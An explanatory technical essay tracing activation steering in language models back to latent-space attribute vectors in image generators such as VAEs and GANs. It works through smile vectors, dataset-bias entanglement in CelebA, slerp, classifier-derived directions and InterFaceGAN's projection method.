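# Activation editing in image models and its extension to language-model steering

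## Activations, latent codes and directions

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the numbers the model computes as it runs. The model then continues from the changed values. Researchers have edited generated pictures in much the same way since about 2015. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) added a "smile vector" to the list of numbers from which a network generates a face, which made the face smile. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) applied the corresponding method to text, starting with GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. For one prompt, "I hate you because", the model without the added vector continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With a vector for "Love" minus "Hate" added, it continued "you are so beautiful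 and I want to be with you forever".

It is a bit odd that activation editing works. As Turner and colleagues remark, adding values to roughly chosen places in memory would make most programs produce nonsense. Why a neural network might be different depends on what the activations are and how the rest of the network uses them.

### Weights and activations

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. For example, if a unit has weights 0.5 and −1, inputs of 4 and 1 give a sum of 1, and the unit outputs 1. Inputs of 4 and 3 give −1, so it outputs 0. These outputs are called activations, and the network computes them afresh for every input. Training sets the weights, which then stay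 fixed. Further training would change the weights, and therefore the model, permanently, whereas an edit to the activations has to be repeated each time the network runs.

An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a score for each label on a list. In a convolutional classifier, each layer has a set of small filters, which are patches of weights a few pixels wide. The network slides each filter across the image and computes one activation at every position, producing a grid of numbers called a feature map or channel. A "unit" in a convolutional layer is one of these maps. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and units in later layers to whole parts of objects. High values on a map mark where these appear in the image. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, found units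 that responded to beds and windows in a network trained only to tell real bedroom photographs from generated ones. The last layers of a classifier combine the maps, usually called features, into the label scores.

### Networks that draw and networks that write

A generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The space of all such codes is the latent space, and each code is one point in it.

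The variational autoencoder, or VAE, comes from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It consists of two networks that train together. The encoder takes an image x and gives a code z (strictly, it gives a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the program draws a value from that range). The decoder takes the code and gives an image. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

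The left-hand term is large when the decoder reproduces the original image well. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes, q, lies from a fixed bell curve centred on zero, p. Subtracting it keeps the codes packed around one region, so an edited code is likely to fall somewhere the decoder can decode well. This is not guaranteed, because White warns of dead zones in latent space that training never covered.

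In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, two networks train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the generator G to counterfeiters and the discriminator D to the police. G turns a code of random numbers into an image, and D gives the probability that an image came from the training data. Both train on the same quantity,

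V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

which D's weights move to increase and G's weights move to decrease. In theory the contest ends with D giving one half for every image. A person could judge the fakes too, but Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders*, give the reason for using a network: training needs the derivative of the judgement, and nobody can differentiate a human.

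The generator of Radford and colleagues spreads 100 random numbers over a small grid with many feature maps, then enlarges the grid in four convolutional steps to a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Its convolutional units help draw a window, for example, whereas a classifier's units respond to one. A plain GAN has no encoder, so it can invent a face but provides no way to find the code of an existing photograph. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, added an encoder by merging a VAE and a GAN, with one network serving as both decoder and generator.

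GPT-2 is a transformer, a different kind of model that does not generate a whole text from a single code. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. In GPT-2-XL this vector has 1,600 numbers. At each position, every layer computes a result from the current vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds that result to the current vector. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds its result to the residual stream, a vector from outside the model can be added in the same way.

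### One addition, three places

Write h for the numbers before the edit and h′ for the numbers after it. The rule behind the smile and the love is

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction, a vector along which one property of the output is supposed to change, and α is the strength, an ordinary number that says how far to go.

For example, suppose a face generator used codes of only two numbers, and the codes averaged (3, 2) for smiling faces and (1, 1) for unsmiling ones. The difference, (2, 1), is a candidate for v. If an unsmiling face has the code h = (0, 2), then α = 1 gives the edited code (0, 2) + (2, 1) = (2, 3). Setting α = 0.5 gives (1, 2.5), which is presumably half a smile, and α = −1 gives (−2, 1), which should make the face glummer.

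In a transformer, h is the residual stream at some layer and position. Turner and colleagues illustrate adding a vector to h with an imaginary model whose residual stream holds one number per position. At the word "I" in "I love dogs", that number is 20. Adding 36 from a vector for weddings gives 56, which the later layers receive.

The formula allows any value of α, but the network works well only within a limited range. In White's example, a code of 100 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, nearly always has a length close to 10. The point halfway between two such codes usually has a length of about 7, more than four standard deviations too short, and White's generator produced visibly poorer images from such midpoints. Adding a long vector has the opposite effect, making the code longer than any the generator was trained on.

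Image researchers have applied edits in three places. The simplest is the latent code, which White and Larsen and colleagues edited. They changed the code before running the generator, which then produced an entirely new image from it.

Editing a generator's hidden layers changes the feature maps partway through generation, which allows a much more local change, such as to one kind of object or one spot on the grid. Radford and colleagues made windows mostly disappear from generated bedrooms by setting 200 feature maps to zero. Setting activations to zero is called ablation, and it fits the rule only loosely because it amounts to adding −h, which differs from image to image, whereas v stays the same.

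A classifier computes labels from features but has no way to convert features back into pixels, so after shifting the features of a photograph, a researcher must search for an image that has the shifted features. Larsen and colleagues describe a closely related search in the style-transfer work of Gatys and colleagues (2015), who optimised an image until its features resembled those of one picture and the correlations among its features resembled those of another.

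Editing the residual stream looks most like editing the hidden layers of a generator, since both change a computation partway through. However, the image precedents that Turner and colleagues name are the smile vectors of Larsen and White, which edit latent codes.

### King minus man plus woman

The image researchers took the idea from text. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) studied a language model whose input layer holds one vector for each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen". In the notation above, h is "king", v is "woman" minus "man", and α is 1. The paper claimed more generally that each relation between words has its own characteristic offset. Using such offsets, it answered almost 40% of a set of syntactic analogy questions correctly,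 which was striking at the time but well below what the queen example might suggest. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) repeated the queen result and introduced a new test set and new model architectures meant to preserve such regularities.

This finding about where words lie relative to each other differs from steering in two ways. First, the word vectors are weights, so "king" has the same vector in every sentence. Second, the experiment ends when the researchers find the nearest vector in the vocabulary, and no model generates text from the result.

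The finding is also weaker than the famous example suggests. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the standard programs exclude the three input words as possible answers. Without this exclusion, accuracy on the usual test set fell from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the nearest vector was that of an input word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". Adding the offset often leaves the result closest to the word it started from. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) shows that a program can still give the correct answer without using the offset. If "queen" is the nearest neighbour of "king", a program that ignores "man" and "woman" altogether will get the question right.

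Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, agree that the analogy test is flawed and replace it with two measures. The first is whether word pairs from two classes, such as countries and capitals, differ in similar directions. The second is whether correctly matched pairs do so in a regular way. They still find that several popular sets of word vectors encode linguistic regularities, though these seem weaker than the original scores suggested.

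Larsen and colleagues name Mikolov's work as their inspiration, and Radford and colleagues set out to see whether the codes of their generator had the same structure. A generator has one advantage over a vocabulary here. It draws whatever the resulting code stands for, with no list of permitted answers, and if the offset was too short to matter then the picture stays the same and anyone can see it. (Which pictures a paper prints is another matter.)

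### Reading a property and changing it

All of this assumes that networks represent properties linearly, meaning that one direction in a network's space corresponds to a property and stays roughly the same whatever else the input contains. Turner and colleagues adopt this hypothesis for language models, using love versus hate as their example. The hypothesis combines two claims, that such a direction exists and that it stays roughly the same across inputs, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other.

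One claim is that the direction can be used to measure the property. The score is the dot product of h and v, found by multiplying them number by number and adding the products. In the example with v = (2, 1), the average smiling code (3, 2) scores 8 and the average unsmiling code (1, 1) scores 3. A cut-off halfway between them, at 5.5, gives a simple classifier, which counts the face at (0, 2) as unsmiling because it scores 2. White tested this with real codes and smile vectors, and classified faces as smiling or not with 87% accuracy in a VAE and 68% in a type of GAN that has an encoder. Always guessing "not smiling" would be right about 52% of the time, since that is the share of unsmiling faces in the dataset.

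The other claim is that moving along the direction changes the output. Adding v raises the score by arithmetic alone, whatever the network. Each unit of α adds 5, so the face at (0, 2) crosses the cut-off at α = 0.7. Whether the mouth changes depends on the decoder. Suppose the decoder draws the background from the first number and the mouth from the second, and most of the smiling people in the training photographs stood outdoors. Both numbers would then help detect a smile. Adding (2, 1) would change the background as well as the mouth, while adding (2, 0) would still raise the smile score by 4 without changing the mouth.

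White proposes using a vector's accuracy at detecting an attribute as a proxy for the quality of an edit, which is understandable because images are hard to score. But a vector that detects an attribute accurately may not edit it well. White's own illustration of faces moving along the smile vector comes from the GAN, where the vector detected smiles less accurately.

In word embeddings, a boundary can also separate two kinds of word even when no single offset leads from one kind to the other. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) drops the assumption that all pairs in a relation share one offset and requires only that a flat boundary separate the two kinds of word. For example, if two countries are at (1, 0) and (1, 4), and their capitals are at (3, 1) and (3, 0), the vertical line x = 2 separates countries from capitals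 perfectly. But the offsets from country to capital are (2, 1) and (2, −4), and adding their average to either country gives a point on the capitals' side of the line that matches neither capital.

The usual tool for reading properties from a language model's activations is a probe, a small linear classifier trained on those activations. Turner and colleagues accept an accurate probe as evidence that a property is represented linearly. They regard it as stronger evidence when adding a direction to the activations changes the text as intended, because the rest of the model must use the direction for the text to change. They claim this causal role only for the limited set of contexts they examined.

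## Attribute vectors computed by averaging images

The simplest way to find a direction for a visual property is to subtract one average from another. A researcher collects the latent codes of some images that have the property and of some that lack it, and computes

v = (1/n₁) Σ zᵢ − (1/n₀) Σ zⱼ,

where the left-hand sum runs over the n₁ codes with the property and the right-hand sum over the n₀ codes without it. The result is an attribute vector. Computing it takes no further training, only the hope that everything else about the images will cancel out. Random differences between the two groups do cancel, given enough images. But if one group contains more men than the other, that difference stays in the vector however large the groups are.

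### Averages of three

Radford and colleagues trained a GAN on about 350,000 faces, which a face detector had found in the results of web searches for people's names. The pictures had no labels and the network had no encoder, so the researchers worked with faces the generator had made, whose codes they already knew. They then did the "king minus man plus woman" sum with those codes. To get a smiling man, for example, one takes the code of a smiling woman, subtracts the code of an unsmiling woman, adds the code of an unsmiling man and runs the generator on the result. (The sum is symmetric, as White points out for analogies in general. Adding a smile to the unsmiling man gives the same code as adding maleness to the smiling woman.)

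For comparison, Radford and colleagues did the same arithmetic directly on pixels, which gave a noisy overlap of several faces because the faces were not aligned. They also added small random amounts to each computed code and generated eight more images, to show that the generator could interpolate around that code.

The results were unstable when each term of the sum used a single face, but became consistent when each term used the average of three codes. The paper gives no reason, but a possible one is that two faces picked for their smiles also differ in hair, pose, age and lighting, and averaging reduces these unrelated differences. In White's example, a code is 100 standard normal numbers and usually has a length of about 10. (The generator's own codes came from a uniform distribution, but the proportions are the same.) The difference between two random codes then has a length of about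 14, and nearly all of it is unrelated to smiling. For two averages of n codes each, the unrelated part has a length of about √(200/n), which is 8 for n = 3 and 0.45 for n = 1,000.

Averaging three faces per group still gives a very noisy vector. This noise was tolerable in the experiment because the output was a new person, so there was no original photograph to compare with if the smiling man also had unexpected hair.

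In a second, more demanding experiment, the researchers made a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right, then added different amounts of it to random faces. They report that this reliably changed the pose. Here readers can compare the faces before and after the edit, but the evidence is still a figure with a handful of faces.

### Averages of a hundred thousand

Larsen and colleagues also took the idea from word vectors, but their model had an encoder, so they could work with real photographs. They used CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 pictures of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "eyeglasses", "bangs" and "pale skin". They trained their combined VAE and GAN on the images alone, then used the labels to sort the encoded photographs into those with and without each attribute. The attribute vector was the mean of the first group minus the mean of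 the second. To edit a photograph, they encoded it, added the attribute vector and decoded the result.

About 48% of the people in CelebA are smiling, so computing a smile vector this way means averaging roughly 97,000 codes for smiling faces and 105,000 for the rest. By the same calculation as before, the random part of the difference shrinks to a length of about 0.04 when each code has 100 numbers.

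Larsen and colleagues describe the edits as "not perfect", but the pictures show recognisable glasses and fringes. When they added a fringe, its colour and texture matched the hair already in the photograph. Editing in latent space made this possible, because the decoder turned the same vector into different pixels depending on the rest of each face's code.

More data cannot fix the faults they found. Adding the vector for "male" tended to add a moustache, because the two go together in CelebA. They warned that the method would have trouble with any strongly correlated attributes, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. They did not measure how often an edit worked. The paper's numerical test of generated attributes used models that received the attributes as inputs during training, so it did not test the vectors.

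The method works with only part of the dataset. In *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016) computed each vector from 1,000 images with the attribute and 1,000 without it. They added the smile vector at strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the smile grew steadily. They also claim that other facial attributes stayed the same, based on a few rows of pictures.

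### Why removing a smile added male features

White computed his smile vector in the same way as Larsen and colleagues, and ran an online service that automatically added smiles to faces or removed them. But when the service removed a smile, it also made the face look more male.

The cause lies in who smiles in CelebA. White gives this breakdown, in which "women" means everyone whom the dataset does not label as male:

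| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% | 48% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% | 52% |

Men make up 17/48, or 35%, of the smiling faces and 25/52, or 48%, of the unsmiling ones. (White's text says that 42% of men and 58% of women smile. His table implies 40% and 53%. The figures in the text are the shares of men and women in the whole dataset, so they are probably a slip.)

A simple additive model shows what this does to the vector. Suppose the code of each face is

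z = c + S·s + M·m + r.

Here c is a constant, s is the pure smile direction and m is the pure male direction. S is 1 for a smiling face and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 for a man and 0 otherwise. The remainder r covers everything else about the face and, by assumption, averages out to the same value in all four groups. Leaving out c and r, which cancel, the mean code of smiling faces is s + 0.35m and the mean code of unsmiling faces is 0.48m. Subtracting gives

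v = s − 0.13m.

Adding v therefore adds a smile and subtracts about an eighth of the male direction, and subtracting v does the reverse. When moving along a direction for one property also changes another, the properties are said to be entangled. Here the entanglement comes entirely from the mix of photographs, so v would combine smiling and maleness even if the generator represented them in perfectly separate directions.

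It is a little surprising that anyone could see an effect as small as an eighth. The edits may have used a strength above 1, which would amplify the male part along with the smile. Other attributes correlated with both gender and smiling could also add to the effect.

White fixed this by copying images until the groups were the same size. For every 100 photographs in the table, this would mean copying images of smiling men until there are 31 instead of 17, and bringing both unsmiling groups up to 31 as well. Men then make up half of the smiling faces and half of the unsmiling ones, so the male term is 0.5m in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This changes the averages but not the network. In White's example picture, removing the smile with the balanced vector no longer adds male features.

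Changing the supposed cause changed the effect, which is reasonable evidence for his explanation. A result from Hou and colleagues fits it less well. They measured the correlations between 13 attribute vectors in their own VAE, and many were as expected. The vector for "attractive", for example, correlated positively with makeup and negatively with "male". But smiling had almost no correlation with most of the others, and the only exception they mention is a weak negative correlation with pale skin. If s and m were at right angles and equally long, the additive model would predict a correlation of about −0.25 between the unbalanced smile and male vectors. Perhaps the pure directions in their network overlapped enough to hide this correlation, or perhaps the additive model is too simple.

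White also applied balancing to smiles and open mouths, where the correlation is much stronger. In CelebA, 36% of faces are smiling with an open mouth, 12% smiling with a closed mouth, 12% unsmiling with an open mouth and 40% unsmiling with a closed mouth. Mouths are open in 75% of smiling faces and 23% of unsmiling ones. The unbalanced smile vector therefore includes 0.52 of the open-mouth vector, four times its male component. Balancing produced two separate vectors, so White could widen a smile without opening the mouth or open the mouth without adding a smile.

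This second correlation is less clearly a fault. White attributes the link between gender and smiling to how the dataset was put together, but people who smile for a photograph do tend to show their teeth. Someone who wants a typical smile might prefer the unbalanced vector. Balancing is useful for controlling the two properties separately.

Balancing also requires a label for each property to be balanced and enough images in each group. Two attributes give four groups, but all 40 would give 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, and CelebA has only about 200,000 images. Even with two attributes, some groups would be nearly empty. To separate moustaches from maleness, one would have to copy the images of the few women labelled as having a moustache many times, and some of those labels are probably wrong.

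### Wrong labels and the blur vector

The CelebA labels contain mistakes. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 of the images. The two disagreed about smiling on 141 images and about oval faces on 466, close to the 500 expected if they had chosen at random. Wu and colleagues also checked the dataset's own labels and judged that 43% of the faces labelled bald were not bald.

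Attribute vectors withstand random mistakes rather well. Suppose a fraction e₁ of the "with" labels and a fraction e₀ of the "without" labels are wrong, and the mislabelled images are otherwise typical of the group they really belong to. Each mean moves part of the way towards the other, and the difference between them becomes (1 − e₁ − e₀) times the correct vector. For baldness, with e₁ = 0.43 and e₀ close to zero, the vector would have a little over half its proper length and still point in the right direction. A larger strength makes up for that. The direction changes only if the mistakes depend on something else in the picture. (The false bald labels may well be of this type, if they mostly went to people with very short hair.)

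White encountered this problem when he tried to sharpen the blurry images that VAEs tend to produce. He used CelebA's label for blurry photographs to compute a blur vector in the usual way, then subtracted it from every code before decoding. The images became sharper, but they also became brighter and showed other unwanted changes.

White concluded that the people who labelled the dataset were more likely to call dark photographs blurry. Photographs taken in poor light may also really be blurrier, because the exposure is longer. Either way, the blurry group is darker on average, so subtracting the vector lightens the picture. White says he could not rebalance the groups because CelebA has no label for brightness. Arguably he could have made one, since a program can calculate an image's average brightness from its pixels.

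Instead, he applied a Gaussian blur filter, which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, to a large set of training images. He then encoded the originals and the blurred copies and subtracted the mean encoding of one group from that of the other, calling the result a synthetic attribute vector. Both groups contain the same people in the same poses and light, so these factors cannot cause a difference between the means. Subtracting this vector reduced the blur without the brightening or the other side effects.

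This method doesn't use the human labels, so the doubtful quality of the blur label doesn't affect it. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA and counted how often the labels of a pair conflicted. After adjusting for how common each attribute is, they found "blurry" to be the least consistent of the 40. Some of the conflicting "blurry" labels may be correct, because two copies of a photograph can differ in sharpness if they were compressed by different amounts.

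Each original and its blurred copy form a contrast pair, two inputs that differ in only one property. Averaging over such pairs isolates a property much better than averaging over two separate groups of images. Getting the pairs is difficult, though. A filter can blur a photograph, but in 2016 no simple filter could make the person in it smile, which is why White needed the smile vector.

### Staying where the network was trained

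Adding an attribute vector to an image's code can produce a code unlike any the decoder was trained on, even when the vector points in the right direction. Moving in a straight line between two codes, for example to morph one face into another, can have the same result.

In White's example, the midpoint has a length of about 7 instead of 10 because each of its 100 numbers is the average of two independent ones. Averaging reduces the mean square of each number from 1 to 1/2, so the length falls from about √100 to about √50.

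White's solution was spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, a formula that animators use to interpolate between rotations. With θ for the angle between codes q₁ and q₂, and μ running from 0 to 1 along the path, it is

slerp(q₁, q₂; μ) = [sin((1 − μ)θ) / sin θ] q₁ + [sin(μθ) / sin θ] q₂.

This path follows the surface of the sphere instead of cutting through the middle. Two random codes in 100 dimensions are nearly at right angles. At the midpoint, with θ = 90° and μ = 0.5, the formula multiplies each code by 0.71, whereas a straight line would multiply each by 0.5. The result has length 0.71 × √200 ≈ 10, the same as each original code. In White's comparison, images from the middle of this path were clearly better than those from straight lines.

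It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Hou and colleagues interpolated along straight lines in a VAE with 100 numbers per code and reported smooth transitions between faces. Radford and colleagues found that every image on their paths between random codes looked plausibly like a bedroom, but White found poor midpoints with the same type of generator. All three papers rely on small sets of pictures, so the results may differ mainly because of how strictly each group judged them.

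Slerp corrects only a code's length, so the path can still cross a dead zone that training never covered. It also needs two endpoints, so it does not directly help when adding an attribute vector. Suppose a code has length 10 and an attribute vector at right angles to it has length 3. Adding the vector at α = 1 gives a length of √109, or 10.4, which is well within the normal range. At α = 3 the length is √181, or 13.5, which is nearly five standard deviations too long. Shrinking the edited code back to length 10 would weaken everything else in it as well.

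Length may also partly explain why averages of three worked for Radford and colleagues. If the codes are independent and centred on zero, adding two single codes and subtracting a third gives a result √3 times as long as a normal code. Replacing each code with an average of three shortens each term by a factor of √3, so the result has the normal length. Radford and colleagues do not mention this, and it may have been luck.

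*Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (Kilcher et al., 2018) changed the distribution from which the codes are drawn, so that many more of them lie close to the origin. A straight line between two codes then stays among likely codes, and slerp becomes unnecessary. Others proposed following the path along which the generated images change least in total, however much it bends in latent space. *Feature-Based Metrics for Exploring the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Laine, 2018) objects that this requires a sensible way to measure how different two images are. The proposal tacitly relies on pixel-by-pixel distance, which is a poor guide to what the images show.

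### Attribute vectors as classifiers

So far nearly all the evidence for attribute vectors has been pictures. White wanted numbers, and got them by using the vectors as dot-product classifiers, for smiles and for CelebA's other 39 attributes. Averaged over all 40, they were correct 86% of the time with a VAE and 84% of the time with a GAN. The best supervised system in his table, one trained on the labels, averaged 87%. (His caption credits that system to a paper from 1994, but the numbers are the ones that Hou and colleagues list for LNets+ANet, a system from 2015.)

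These accuracies are less impressive than they seem, because most of the attributes are rare and a program can score well on a rare attribute by always answering no. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) tested a classifier that ignores the image and always gives the more common answer for each attribute. It was right about 80% of the time. White's vectors, made by subtraction in networks trained without labels, score 6 and 4 points above this baseline, and the best supervised system in his table scores 7 points above it. The weakest system in the table, at 79%, scores slightly below it.

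*Striking the Right Balance with Uncertainty* (2019) lists how uneven each attribute is, which makes it possible to check White's results one by one. These are the percentages for seven of them:

| Attribute | Always giving the commoner answer | VAE vector | GAN vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 52 | 87 | 68 |
| Mouth open | 52 | 78 | 67 |
| Male | 58 | 81 | 80 |
| Eyeglasses | 94 | 95 | 94 |
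| Blurry | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Moustache | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Bald | 98 | 98 | 98 |

The smile vector passes this test easily, at least in the VAE. The 98% accuracy for baldness, the highest in White's results, is no better than answering "not bald" every time. For 27 of the 40 attributes, the VAE's accuracy is within two points of the baseline of always giving the more common answer. The seven most evenly divided attributes (attractive, mouth open, smiling, lipstick, high cheekbones, male and heavy makeup) account for more than four fifths of its total advantage over that baseline. The rates may vary a little between the images White tested on and the rest of the dataset, so differences of a point or two in either direction are not meaningful.

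This does not prove that the vectors for rare attributes are bad, because plain accuracy can make a useful detector look worse than a useless one. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024) reports that about 2.3% of the faces in CelebA are labelled bald. Given 1,000 faces, a classifier might find 20 of the 23 bald ones and wrongly label 49 of the other 977 as bald. It would be right 94.8% of the time, compared with 97.7% for never answering "bald", though it has clearly learned something about baldness.

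*Striking the Right Balance with Uncertainty* uses a fairer measure called balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a classifier gets right. The imaginary classifier scores 91%, and one that always gives the same answer scores 50%. PANDA, one of the supervised systems in White's table, has a plain accuracy of 77% or 86% on blurry photographs, depending on the version. But its balanced accuracy in the 2019 comparison is 50%, the same as a classifier that ignores the image. White does not report balanced accuracy, so his results don't show whether his vectors for rare attributes could detect them at all.

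Almost any method would do badly on some attributes because of their labels. White's vectors scored 71% to 72% on oval faces, no better than always guessing the more common answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to recognise CelebA's attributes, and it missed more than half of the faces labelled oval until they gave the rarer labels extra weight in training. Wu's two annotators often disagreed about which faces were oval, so the labels may not have reflected much that the network or the vector could detect.

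A vector can work well for editing an attribute but be a poor detector of it, as happens with glasses. Larsen et al. and Hou et al. both present glasses as a successful edit, and the glasses are clearly visible in their images. In White's table, the eyeglasses vector detects glasses with 95% accuracy in the VAE and 94% in the GAN, but answering "no glasses" every time would be 94% accurate.

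## Directions found by classifiers, principal components or training

An attribute vector is the difference between two averages, so it picks up every way in which the two groups of images differ. Researchers can instead train a classifier to separate the codes and take the direction from its boundary. Without labels, they can find the directions along which codes or images vary most, then see what each one does. They can also choose an edit that an ordinary program can perform, such as zooming in, and train a vector to reproduce it. Researchers use nearly all of these directions for the same edit as before, h′ = h + αv, except in TCAV, which uses its direction only for measurement.

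### Fitting a boundary in latent space

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced InterFaceGAN in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. The method starts from a trained generator. Their main generator was PGGAN, trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. It turns a code of 512 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution into a face of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They generated 500,000 faces from random codes, and a separate network trained on CelebA's labels scored each face for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses.

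For each attribute, the researchers kept the codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, because the scoring network is unreliable on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces. They used 70% of these codes to train a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. The direction is the unit vector n perpendicular to this boundary, and the edit changes a code z to z + αn.

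The boundaries correctly classified 96% to 100% of the extreme faces held back from training. On 480,000 ordinary faces, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose. The 80% accuracy for glasses is probably lower than the accuracy of answering "no glasses" every time, since the paper describes glasses as very rare in PGGAN's output.

A classifier may not improve on averaging here. Shen and colleagues assume that an attribute's score rises in proportion to n·z. If that is true and the codes are standard normal, high-scoring and low-scoring codes differ on average only along n, so subtracting their means would give the same direction.

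The two methods give different directions when codes spread more in some directions than in others. In the earlier example, the smile vector was (2, 1). If the first number has a standard deviation of 2 within each group and the second has a standard deviation of 1, the best boundary has a normal proportional to (2/4, 1/1), or (0.5, 1), which gives less weight to the noisier number. This direction is better for detecting smiles but probably not for editing them, because smiling faces differ from unsmiling ones by (2, 1) on average.

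InterFaceGAN is practical because a generator can supply any number of faces, each already paired with its code. People can also provide the labels. The researchers hand-labelled 4,000 faces with visible defects, fitted a boundary, and repaired some faces by moving their codes towards the defect-free side.

### Taking gender out of an age edit

When Shen and colleagues edited faces to look older, the faces also tended to become male. The age and gender directions overlap, with a dot product of 0.49 between their normals, where 0 would mean a right angle and 1 the same direction. The dot product was 0.52 for gender and glasses and 0.38 for age and glasses. The pose and smile directions were almost at right angles to all the others.

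Their remedy, which they call conditional manipulation, replaces the direction n₁ with

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂,

which subtracts the part of n₁ that lies along n₂. For example, let the age direction be n₁ = (1, 0) and the gender direction n₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so each step along n₁ also raises the gender score by 0.6. The new direction is (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). Its dot product with n₂ is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so the gender score stays where it was. But its dot product with n₁ is only 0.64, so the face ages more slowly. Getting the original amount of ageing takes α = 1.56 and moves the code 25% further in total.

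Projection and balancing both aim to separate two properties, but they correct different faults. White's smile vector came to s − 0.13m, where s and m are the pure smile and male directions, because fewer men than women smile in CelebA. Balancing the photographs gives s exactly. Projection uses the male vector, which by the same arithmetic is m − 0.13s when the photographs are unbalanced. If s and m are at right angles and equally long, projecting the smile vector off this male vector gives about 0.97s + 0.13m. The result is at right angles to the male vector, but that vector includes a negative smile component, so adding a smile now adds male features instead of removing them.

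In PGGAN, the overlap seems to lie in the generator. In *InterFaceGAN*, a longer version of the work, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) found similar correlations between attributes in the training photographs, the generated faces and the boundaries. The generator had apparently learned that older people in the photographs are more often men and more often wear glasses.

Balancing helps less in this case. Suppose someone sorts the codes of the two-dimensional example into four groups (old or young, male or female), weights the groups equally and subtracts the means. For standard normal codes, the resulting vector still raises the gender score by about 0.25 for every unit of age, down from 0.6 without balancing, because the old men score as more male than the young men and a yes-or-no label can't correct for that. Projection removes the overlap completely if the scores are linear. It is also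 easier to extend to many attributes, because each one needs only its own direction, whereas balancing doubles the number of groups with each added attribute.

StyleGAN uses a small network to convert z into another code, w, which it feeds to every layer. Projection separated age from glasses when the researchers edited z, but not when they edited w. Nearly all the boundaries among the w codes were already at right angles, so there was almost nothing to subtract. Making a face older by editing w still gave it glasses, which shows that directions at right angles do not guarantee independent edits. Shen and colleagues conclude that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that includes glasses even though it is at right angles to the glasses direction. The longer version of their paper suggests that the linear boundaries may simply be inaccurate there, because w does not follow a normal distribution.

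### How well the linear model predicts side effects

The 2020 version of InterFaceGAN also measures the effects of the edits. Shen and colleagues edited 2,000 generated faces and ran the scoring network on them again. In PGGAN, moving along the gender direction raised the gender score by 0.59, and moving along the age direction raised the age score by 0.50. Moving along the glasses direction raised the gender score more (0.37) than the glasses score (0.24).

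The researchers remark that the side effects are asymmetric. Adding glasses ages a face considerably, while ageing it hardly adds glasses. This may look like evidence against a linear model, because n₁·n₂ is the same in both orders. But in their model each attribute also has its own rate λ, the amount by which its score changes per step. Moving along n₁ should change the other score by λ₂(n₁·n₂). Taking the rates from the intended effects, and assuming that every edit used the same strength, gives these predictions:

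| Edit | Side effect on | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Gender | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Age | Glasses | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gender | Age | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gender | Glasses | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Glasses | Gender | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Glasses | Age | 0.19 | 0.19 |

That is a rather good fit for such a simple model, and it explains the asymmetry: the glasses score just moves slowly.

The edits changed identity more than a viewer of the chosen pictures might expect. Shen and colleagues used a face recognition network to measure the distance between each face before and after the edit, where 0 means the same person. For PGGAN's faces, the distance was 0.24 for smiling, 0.55 for adding glasses and 0.61 for changing gender. They note that people wear glasses as a disguise. Some of the 0.55 presumably comes from the changes in age and gender that accompany the glasses.

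The edits worked near the boundary, but more than about 5 units away, the face no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one in a million random codes lie that far out, so the generator's training had included practically no such codes.

### Measuring sensitivity without editing

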